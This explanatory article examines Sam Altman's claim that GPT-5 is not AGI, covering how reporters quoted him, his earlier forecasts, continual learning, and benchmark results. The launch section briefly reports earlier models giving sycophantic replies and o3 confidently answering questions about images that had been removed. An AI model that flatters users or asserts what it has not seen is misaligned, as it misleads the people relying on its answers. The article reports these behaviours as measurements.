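# Sam Altman's August 2025 statement that GPT-5 is not AGI

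## What did Altman say about GPT-5, and had he predicted AGI for 2025?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 700 million people used each week in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, a co-founder, is its chief executive. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. Both are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write and reason. The day before the release, Altman told reporters that GPT-5 was "generally intelligent" but not artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

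AGI roughly means AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work, but there is no agreed exact definition. OpenAI's own definition is in its Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. There, OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't cover how a system gets its abilities or whether it keeps learning. The Charter also calls the timeline to AGI uncertain.

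### The briefing of 6 August 2025

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, dates the press briefing to Wednesday, the day before the launch. Altman's remarks on the embargoed video call reached the public through reporters' accounts, which differ slightly.

The fullest version of Altman's statement comes from Business Insider, whose quotations Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* reprinted the following week. Altman calls GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but immediately qualifies this. By the definition of AGI that most people use, he said, "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important". One big gap was that GPT-5 does not continuously learn, meaning it retains nothing from what it encounters after release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* (2025)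 has nearly the same sentence about what is missing, including Altman's self-correction from one thing to many.

The versions part company over what Altman thought continuous learning had to do with AGI:

- In Business Insider's transcription, learning of this kind is "something that to me feels like AGI".
- In the report by the news agency AFP, which ScienceAlert carried, it is something that "feels like it should be part of an AGI".

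In AFP's wording, AGI requires continuous learning but might require other things too. Business Insider's wording allows a much stronger reading, that continuous learning more or less *is* AGI, so GPT-5 would qualify if it could learn on the job. GPT-5 is not AGI on either reading, but the difference would matter for the next model, because on the stronger reading OpenAI had only one problem left to solve before reaching AGI.

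AFP's version is probably nearer to what Altman meant. It has the longer phrase at this point, and tidying a quotation normally removes words, though AFP seems to have done some tidying, since its version lacks a "you know" and a repetition that Business Insider's keeps. Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* also paraphrases Altman as calling the ability to learn and improve a likely key component of AGI. The remark about "many things", which is in Business Insider's own transcription, also fits poorly with the stronger reading. AFP left that remark out, so its readers learned of only one missing ability, although Altman had mentioned several.

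A second, larger discrepancy concerns how close Altman said GPT-5 was to AGI. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from the news outlet Puck, quotes him calling GPT-5 "very A.G.I.-like". In the longer quotation in Windows Central, he looks back at older models such as GPT-3 and calls GPT-5 "a significant fraction of the way to something very AGI-like". He may have used the phrase twice. If he used it only once, the shorter quotation overstates his claim by leaving out "a significant fraction of the way to".

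Reporters agree more closely on his description of GPT-5 as a significant step. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, quotes it as "a significant step along the path to AGI" and adds that Altman was quick to say the model had not reached AGI. Newser's *Our ChatGPT Overlords Have an Update* gives the wording as "our path". CP24's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025), a longer copy of the AFP report, describes a step toward "models that are really capable" in a sentence that does not mention AGI. He could easily have said both.

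Altman did not say how much further there was to go. He told the reporters that "orders of magnitude more gains" lay ahead, but that they would require an enormous amount of computing power. When one reporter asked whether models still improve predictably with more data and computation, Goldman reports that he answered "absolutely". His answer was optimistic, but it leaves open whether more computation would supply the learning ability he had just described as missing.

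Altman's most widely repeated comparison was between the models and people. He said talking to GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, who might give a right answer or "something crazy". GPT-4 felt like a college student, and GPT-5 was the first model to feel like "a PhD-level expert in any topic". By launch day, the comparison in Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here* was to a whole team of these experts "in your pocket". The comparison describes what talking to the model feels like. A person with a doctorate also remembers last month's work and gets better at the job, which Altman had said GPT-5 could not do. The two remarks are therefore consistent, but they leave different impressions, and outlets chose different ones for their headlines. Fox Business used the experts, while VentureBeat used "not AGI".

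VentureBeat's reporter also asked OpenAI in writing whether it considered GPT-5 to be AGI, and whether the model would affect its negotiations with Microsoft, its largest backer, whose contract with OpenAI gave the term legal significance. A spokesperson replied that GPT-5 "meets some early criteria for AGI" but had not reached "fully human-level AGI". The spokesperson cited limits in persistent memory, autonomy and adaptability across tasks, while Altman had given only one example. The spokesperson also called AGI a weakly defined term and said OpenAI would rather work on these abilities than speculate about timelines.

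Altman went further in the same week, telling CNBC that AGI is "not a super-useful term". In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) treats the remark as a striking retreat for the head of a company that had built itself on the idea. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Goldman that the remark was a way to avoid regulation and had little to do with scientific humility. Tegmark may be right about the motive. But the remark was less of a retreat than it looks, because Altman had been complaining about the word for at least nine months, often in the same conversations in which he raised expectations of AGI itself.

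### What he had said before

The idea that Altman had promised AGI for 2025 goes back to a November 2024 video interview with Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Near the end, Tan asked what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. Altman replied "AGI" and said he was excited for it. He then seems to have started again, asking himself what he was excited for, and named the child he was expecting, which he called the thing he was most excited for ever. The transcript of Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* doesn't name the speakers, but Al-Sibai (2024), in *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He’s Excited About Next Year*, attributes "AGI" to Altman. Al-Sibai found his manner "almost flippant" but still took the answer to suggest that AGI would arrive within the next calendar year.

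Altman had answered the question at more length earlier in the interview. He told Tan that OpenAI felt, for the first time, that it knew what to do. But getting from there to AGI "will still take a huge amount of work", there were "known unknowns", and "it'll take a while". He called AGI a "badly overloaded word" and put the company's newest model, o1, at the second level of a five-level scale of progress. He expected the third level, agents that carry out longer tasks on their own, to come soon, "faster than people expect". On superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, he talked of progress compounding for another three, six or nine years.

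It is hard to read that conversation as a forecast of AGI within fourteen months, especially given what Altman had told the podcast 20VC only days before. Al-Sibai reports that he guessed people would be saying in five years that the AGI moment "came and went", with society surprisingly little changed.

The second supposed promise came in "Reflections", a post on Altman's blog in early January 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", without giving a date in that sentence. In the next sentence, he wrote that 2025 may be the year when AI agents first "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce.

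TIME distinguished the two claims, but TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) conflated them. Its summary says Altman predicts "we will achieve AGI in 2025", but the passage it quotes as evidence, the one just described, contains no such prediction. The headline also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman's post presents superintelligence as the aim *beyond* AGI. The article notes that Alan Thompson, who runs a public countdown to AGI, had moved it to 88% complete, partly because of Altman's comments.

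Not every journalist made this mistake, but it was easy to make. Altman wrote "we know how to build AGI" and mentioned "in 2025" in the next sentence, so an inattentive reader could take the year as his date for AGI.

He did give a timeframe for AGI that month, in an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January. According to TIME, he said he thought AGI would "probably get developed during [Trump's] term", which runs from January 2025 to January 2029. This was the closest he came to a considered forecast in this period, because he named an event, gave a time range and called it probable. The range includes 2025, but only as its first year.

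In the same interview, Altman weakened the forecast by criticizing the term AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him calling it "a very sloppy term" and saying that one can find people who would apply it to each of OpenAI's five levels. If some people would already call a chatbot AGI, a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2029 does not rule out much. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, reported the date and observed that Altman had admitted to moving the goalposts. PYMNTS reported in its headline that an OpenAI model had passed an "AGI Threshold", apparently because the interview had touched on a test called ARC-AGI.

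By the middle of January, OpenAI employees were posting teasers about new reasoning models, and some readers on X concluded that the company already had AGI in secret, which went beyond anything Altman had said. On 20 January he wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Nolan (2025) reported the post the same day in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. Altman also said that some "cool stuff" was on the way and asked people to cut their expectations "100x".

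### Between January and the launch

In the months before August, Altman said little in public to suggest that GPT-5 would be AGI. At the data company Snowflake's June conference, he said that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", since people define it differently and the same person often defines it in more than one way. AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) presents this as part of a larger argument that the steady growth in what models can do matters more than when someone calls them AGI.

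Altman was even vaguer about GPT-5 itself. On OpenAI's own podcast, he said he expected it "probably sometime this summer". When the host, Andrew Mayne, asked whether one could tell GPT-5 from a very good GPT-4.5, Altman answered "not necessarily" and said OpenAI could keep improving the older model or at some point decide to call it five. He would hardly have treated the version number as a matter of taste if he had been about to announce AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*, he also thought that existing models had "well surpassed" the definitions of AGI most people would have offered five years earlier, and that more people would believe each year that AGI had arrived. He did not yet believe it himself, even about o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time.

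Altman followed the same pattern in August. He praised GPT-5 highly at the briefing, would not call it AGI, and soon afterwards complained about the term.

### Did a forecast fail?

The argument that Altman's statement contradicted an earlier forecast starts with a widely shared clip in which he was asked about 2025 and said AGI. He was running the company most likely to know, and in August 2025 his best model was, by his own account, not AGI. Goldman, writing later that month, still reported that he had told Y Combinator that AGI "might be achieved in 2025". Strictly, the briefing could not have refuted such a forecast, because the year had almost five months left. But people had pinned their hopes on GPT-5, and Kevin Okemwa of Windows Central admits he had expected OpenAI to declare AGI at the launch.

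Almost all of Altman's longer statements point the other way. He told Tan that AGI would take a while, predicted agents rather than AGI for 2025 in "Reflections", and gave Bloomberg a four-year window. The one-word answer is the exception, and he replaced it with another a moment later. On this evidence, he did not seriously forecast AGI for 2025, and GPT-5's falling short does not contradict his actual forecast, which was for AGI within the presidential term. It is also unclear what would count as a missed forecast, given how he uses the term "AGI". In a later interview, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, he proposed agreeing that AGI had already gone "whooshing by".

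That does not clear him entirely. TIME records that in December 2024, between the Tan interview and "Reflections", he was still saying AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think". Goldman notes that such talk helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars. The correction of 20 January denied only that AGI existed and that OpenAI would release it in February. TechRadar had already reported that Altman expected AGI within the year, and he could have denied that in the same post.

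## Why did GPT-5 not count as AGI?

Altman did not consider GPT-5 to be AGI mainly because it does not learn from what it encounters after release. OpenAI and its competitors build language models without this ability, and a model that only gave better answers would still lack it.

### What GPT-5 keeps and what it loses

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it continues a piece of text. During training, a computer compares the model's output with real text or graded answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The company releases the model once training stops, and chatting with GPT-5 doesn't change its weights. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

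A chatbot can still pick up information during a conversation through its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Suppose a shipping firm uses GPT-5 to write a weekly report on late deliveries. On Monday the manager tells it to ignore delays of under an hour and mentions that one depot always files its figures a day late. GPT-5 applies both points for the rest of the chat, because they remain in the context window and the model processes them again for every answer. On Tuesday the manager opens a new chat and has to explain both points again.

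ChatGPT's memory feature helps a little, because it can save a note about the one-hour rule and insert it into later chats. But the note only adds text to the context window, and the model's weights don't change even after a hundred reports.

A new employee would get the same two instructions. Six months later, she would also know which customers complain and which figures tend to be wrong, even though nobody had told her. She might struggle to write it all down, but GPT-5 can keep such knowledge only if someone puts it into words.

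### Why not just keep training?

OpenAI could, in principle, keep adjusting GPT-5's weights with each day's conversations. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. It happens because a model's skills share the same weights. Training a model on delivery reports, for example, changes the weights to make it better at delivery reports, and the basic procedure doesn't check whether its French or algebra gets worse. Researchers described the problem in the 1980s, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

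One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Instead of minimizing only the error on the new data, $L_{new}(\theta)$, training minimizes

$$L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the model's old skills but slows its learning of new ones. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls this a dilemma between plasticity and stability, and notes that continuous training also takes a lot of computing resources.

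Some researchers avoid the dilemma by leaving the original weights unchanged. In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) instead train small corrections to the model's internal signals. *DYNA* (2026) stores new information in an external database, which rules out forgetting because the model never changes. For the same reason, I expect such a database to supply facts more readily than skills. Researchers were still proposing new remedies in October 2026, such as the one in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*.

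### Is this the main thing missing?

Two months before the launch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the lack of continuous learning was a huge obstacle to getting humanlike work out of language models. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models five out of ten. A human editor might start worse but would improve by noticing small things about what the audience likes. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method by which no student would learn to play, however good the notes became. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

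A hundred hours of one person's podcast work is limited evidence. Miessler replies in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that these limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. That doesn't really answer the argument, because even a more skilled user still has to write instructions for a model that doesn't retain what it learned in earlier sessions.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a better reply in the comments under Patel's essay. He thinks a little extra training would probably fix the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this training into an easy-to-use product. He sees other bottlenecks for most useful work, since models in mid-2025 failed to match human programmers given three hours, which is too short for a person to gain much experience of a job. Greenblatt accepts that models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning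 from few examples, but regards both as differences of degree. If he is right, Altman had identified a real gap in GPT-5, though perhaps not the one that most limited its usefulness.

Frequent retraining might also be a close enough substitute for continuous learning. Another commenter, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects companies to train their models further every week, and eventually every day, on data from the models' own work. But a shared update would not by itself give the shipping firm a model with experience of its own depots.

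Progress since GPT-5 is easiest to see in longer contexts and better notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, reports a score of 96.3% on a test of finding items in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the model can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. These features address one of Patel's complaints, that a coding assistant would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

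Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. The claim about days now looks outdated, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days. It is much less clear whether notes can replace six months of experience in a job.

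None of this is continuous learning in Altman's sense. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses notes and searches, but does not describe any change to its weights after release. *CLaaS* does train on experience from deployment, but it is a research system. On the public evidence, no deployed frontier model updates its own weights as it works. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, and the human-level version to take another five to ten years.

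He also thought the companies' spending was evidence that AGI is not imminent. In a passage that *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces, he points out that they pay for special training in web browsers and Excel. He argues that this money is wasted if models will soon teach themselves such skills, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. I don't find this decisive, since a company might want a model that can use Excel this year whatever it expects of later models.

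### Could GPT-5 do most paid work?

A model with fixed weights could meet OpenAI's Charter definition if it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. GPT-5 scored 39.0%. The paper calls this a win rate, but it probably includes ties, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives almost the same figure, 38.8%, for wins and ties together. If so, the experts preferred the human's work most of the time.

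The study also shows why speed doesn't make up for this. On average, a human expert needed $H = 404$ minutes for a task and GPT-5 about $M = 4.5$, some 90 times less. But someone has to check the result, which takes about $R = 109$ minutes, and redo the work when it isn't good enough. With a success rate $w$ of 0.39, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

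The expert therefore works only about 1.12 times faster with GPT-5 than without it.

GDPval is also easier than a real job, since each task comes with full instructions and requires no conversation with coworkers. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. An experienced employee would often know that context already, so the lack of continuous learning probably counts against GPT-5 under the Charter definition as well.

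*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. The projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average. AI agents received the original brief and files, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the human's. GPT-5 passed on 1.7% of projects, or about four, and the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5%. Many failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

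Scores on both tests have risen a great deal since:

| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | not given | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | not given | 41.3% |

The GDPval figure for GPT-5.5 comes from BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA*, and the middle two Remote Labor Index figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published the last two. The setups differ, so small gaps between models mean little.

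The GPT-5.5 row shows why the Charter definition is hard to apply. The model matched or beat professionals in about 85% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only about 6% of freelance projects in the other test. OpenAI had already described GPT-5.2 as performing at or above human expert level on GDPval, but it completed only one freelance project in forty. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply the full automation of a profession. GPT-5 fell short on both tests, so the choice of test makes no difference in its case.

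### Where was it on OpenAI's five levels?

The five levels of OpenAI's scale of progress are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. A reasoner solves problems about as well as a highly educated person, an agent carries out longer tasks for a user, an innovator helps invent things, and an AI at the top level does the work of a whole organization.

GPT-5 belongs at the second level, like o1 before it, and partly at the third. It could use tools and carry out tasks on its own, but few clients would hire an agent that completes only four of 240 freelance projects. This placement is a judgment, because the levels have no pass marks. The levels also don't include continuous learning, though an AI would probably need that or some substitute for it to run an organization for a year.

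### A score of 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such judgments with a numerical score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Their version has ten abilities worth 10% each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

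| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

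Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information, which is close to what Altman said was missing. The sample questions include recalling the name of somebody the user introduced yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 and GPT-4 both scored zero on all three parts. That seems a little harsh, because a chatbot with saved notes could answer some of the questions, but the paper treats retrieval from stored documents as a workaround rather than as memory. Max Tegmark, one of the paper's many co-authors, had accused Altman that August of dodging regulation, but the two largely agreed on what GPT-5 lacked.

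The total score is easier to criticize than the zero for memory storage. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights let a system earn points for speed even if it retains nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, saying that other weights could be reasonable and that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

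GPT-5's score also depends on the choice of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones and split what an older version of the theory treated as a single memory factor. The split is fairly arbitrary, but undoing it and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score only slightly, from 57% to about 61%.

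Changing how the scores are averaged has a far larger effect. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ordinary averages with geometric means, which multiply the scores together before taking a root, so that a high score in one area can't make up for a near-zero score in another. On working memory, GPT-5's ordinary average is 43.8 out of 100 and its geometric mean is 1.9. Over all ten abilities, a strict geometric mean would be zero for both GPT-5 and GPT-4, because each model scores zero on at least one ability, and this would hide the large difference between them. The separate scores are therefore more informative than any total, and 57% does not mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI.

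### A moving target

Hendrycks and colleagues also complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI masters tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Altman had made a similar point on OpenAI's podcast. On this view, the judgment that GPT-5 is not AGI may reflect rising expectations more than GPT-5's abilities.

The charge of moving the goalposts has some merit, and it applies to Altman too, because he judged GPT-5 by its lack of continuous learning, an ability that OpenAI's own definition of AGI leaves out. But GPT-5 also fell far short of that much older definition, which is in OpenAI's Charter, so he didn't need a new criterion to conclude that it wasn't AGI. Researchers had also been working on catastrophic forgetting, an obstacle to continuous learning, for more than thirty years, so nobody invented the criterion to exclude GPT-5.

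Of these definitions, *A Definition of AGI* supports Altman's conclusion for the reason closest to his own, since it gives GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. It also marks the model down for weak vision, slow responses and made-up facts. GPT-5 fell short of the Charter definition because its work wasn't good enough. Under the five levels, it is unclear whether GPT-5 was AGI without a rule for which level counts.

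Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which is still less than half of the projects but about 24 times GPT-5's score. The gain did not require a model that learns on the job. If such gains continue, a model with fixed weights could meet the Charter definition without being able to learn on the job, the ability Altman said GPT-5 lacked.

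## Was GPT-5 received as a significant step?

Altman had described GPT-5 at the briefing as a significant step towards AGI, which it could be without being AGI itself. Much of the early coverage doubted that it was such a step, but often didn't separate how well the launch had gone from how capable the model was. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), for example, reported that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores. It reported that users complained partly that the model struggled with basic tasks and partly that they could no longer use the older models, a complaint unrelated to GPT-5's ability.

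### A messy launch

The trouble began during the livestream on 7 August, when OpenAI showed bar charts whose bars didn't match their labels. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that a bar labeled 69.1% was as tall as one labeled 30.8%, and a bar labeled 52.8% was taller than both. On a chart about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, whose headline quotes Altman, reports his explanation that the numbers on one slide were right and only the bars were wrong, but that another slide had wrong numbers too.

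A more serious fault was that the router, which selects the model that answers each question in ChatGPT, didn't work for part of launch day. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answers most questions, a slower reasoning model takes the harder ones, and the router chooses between them based on the question's difficulty, the tools it needs and whether the user has written something like "think hard about this". Altman said afterwards that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that he admitted to the faulty switching the day after the launch.

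Some people who tried a hard problem on the first day therefore probably judged GPT-5 by its fast model. Even with a working router, they might not have seen the model that OpenAI tested, because OpenAI ran its benchmarks at a high reasoning-effort setting, which it calls the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

Most of the anger was about the removal of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's previous default. GPT-5 replaced it and four other models at once, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that users had no warning. Some had relied on GPT-4o for company. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said the model had helped with anxiety and depression. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition for GPT-4o's return within days.

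OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. In tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, and OpenAI warned on the launch page that such changes can make users less satisfied. So the coldness people complained about was partly intended, and it isn't evidence that the model was less capable. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and OpenAI raised their limits on the reasoning model.

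On 14 August, Altman and other executives had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said, according to The Verge, as quoted in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* has "definitely" instead of "totally", but it relies partly on handwritten notes from a loud restaurant. Altman added that OpenAI had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight for so many users.

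Altman admitted that OpenAI had handled GPT-5's rollout badly, but he did not concede that the model was weak. In Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up*, he says that traffic from developers who build the models into their own software had doubled in 48 hours. He also told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

### The critics' case

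Critics could measure GPT-5 against Altman's own prediction. In March 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with what was coming (Fortune, 2024). He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, thought GPT-5 was nowhere near a significant step. In *GPT-5*, an essay written in the days after the launch, he says that people had seen GPT-4 as a radical advance, while GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. He adds that GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, still broke the rules of chess, and failed in his experiments with images. He concedes that it is "not a terrible model", that it got several of his own questions right and that it may be a moderate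 improvement.

Marcus argues that these failures persist because language models do badly on problems that differ enough from their training data, and that making the models bigger won't fix this. He says several companies tried to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5 and all ran into the same weakness. He recommends combining neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world.

In MIT Technology Review, Grace Huckins compared GPT-5 with o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. She considered o1 a major technological advance and GPT-5 "above all else, a refined product". She wrote that Altman might be right that GPT-5 was a step towards AGI, but if so, it was a very small one.

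The University of Edinburgh piece *GPT-5*, which first appeared on 11 August 2025, asks whether AI has "just plateaued". Marcus, in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, names the AI scholar Michael Rovatsos as its author. Rovatsos considers GPT-5's router the main innovation and speculates that the reasoning model just queries existing models repeatedly. He argues that by working on routing, OpenAI may have been admitting that language models can't get much better. He notes that GPT-5 scored at most 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects, slightly below the 44% reported for Grok 4.

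The guess about the reasoning model fits poorly with OpenAI's account, in which the fast model and the reasoning model are both part of GPT-5 and replace the older ones. The exam score is also weak evidence of a plateau, because the best model had scored 8% when the test came out in early 2025. Scoring below Grok 4 suggests that OpenAI had lost its lead, but neither that result nor Marcus's comparison suggests that AI had stopped improving.

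### How large was the step?

OpenAI's own results show an uneven improvement. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives 88.9% for the earlier o3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and the nearest rival 74.5%. That lead means little because OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed the other 23.

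Reliability improved more. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web search on, answers from GPT-5's reasoning model were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. OpenAI also said on the launch page that GPT-5 was at least comparable to experts in roughly half of cases on an internal test of professional work. That figure now looks high, because GDPval later put it at about 39%.

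Outside testers found a smaller lead over competitors. Wildeford reports in *GPT-5* that the model matched Google's and xAI's models on a set of PhD-level science questions and was no better than Grok 4 on abstract puzzles. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it improved on earlier models by about as much as expected from the trend.

The evaluation group METR has a measure that covers all of these OpenAI models, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of completing it is roughly

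$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's time horizon. For GPT-5, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is a measure of difficulty, and a model usually needs much less time than a person for the tasks it completes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

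In January 2026, METR estimated the horizons again with more tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both versions, in minutes, with the range of uncertainty in brackets:

| Model | First estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

The ranges are wide because METR has few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230, and the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The ranges for o3 and GPT-5 overlap considerably, but both models attempted the same tasks, so an unrepresentative selection would tend to shift both estimates in the same direction.

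One can also check GPT-5 against the earlier trend. METR had found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, so the trend predicted a horizon of

$$94 \times 2^{113/196} \approx 140 \text{ minutes}$$

METR's first estimate was 138. Such a close match is partly luck, given the uncertainty, but it is hard to see a stall or a leap in these numbers.

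The research group Epoch AI used METR's first estimates to test roughly what Altman had forecast to Fridman. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, then 4.6 in 29 months. Each doubling took a little over six months in both periods, so by this measure Altman's forecast was roughly right.

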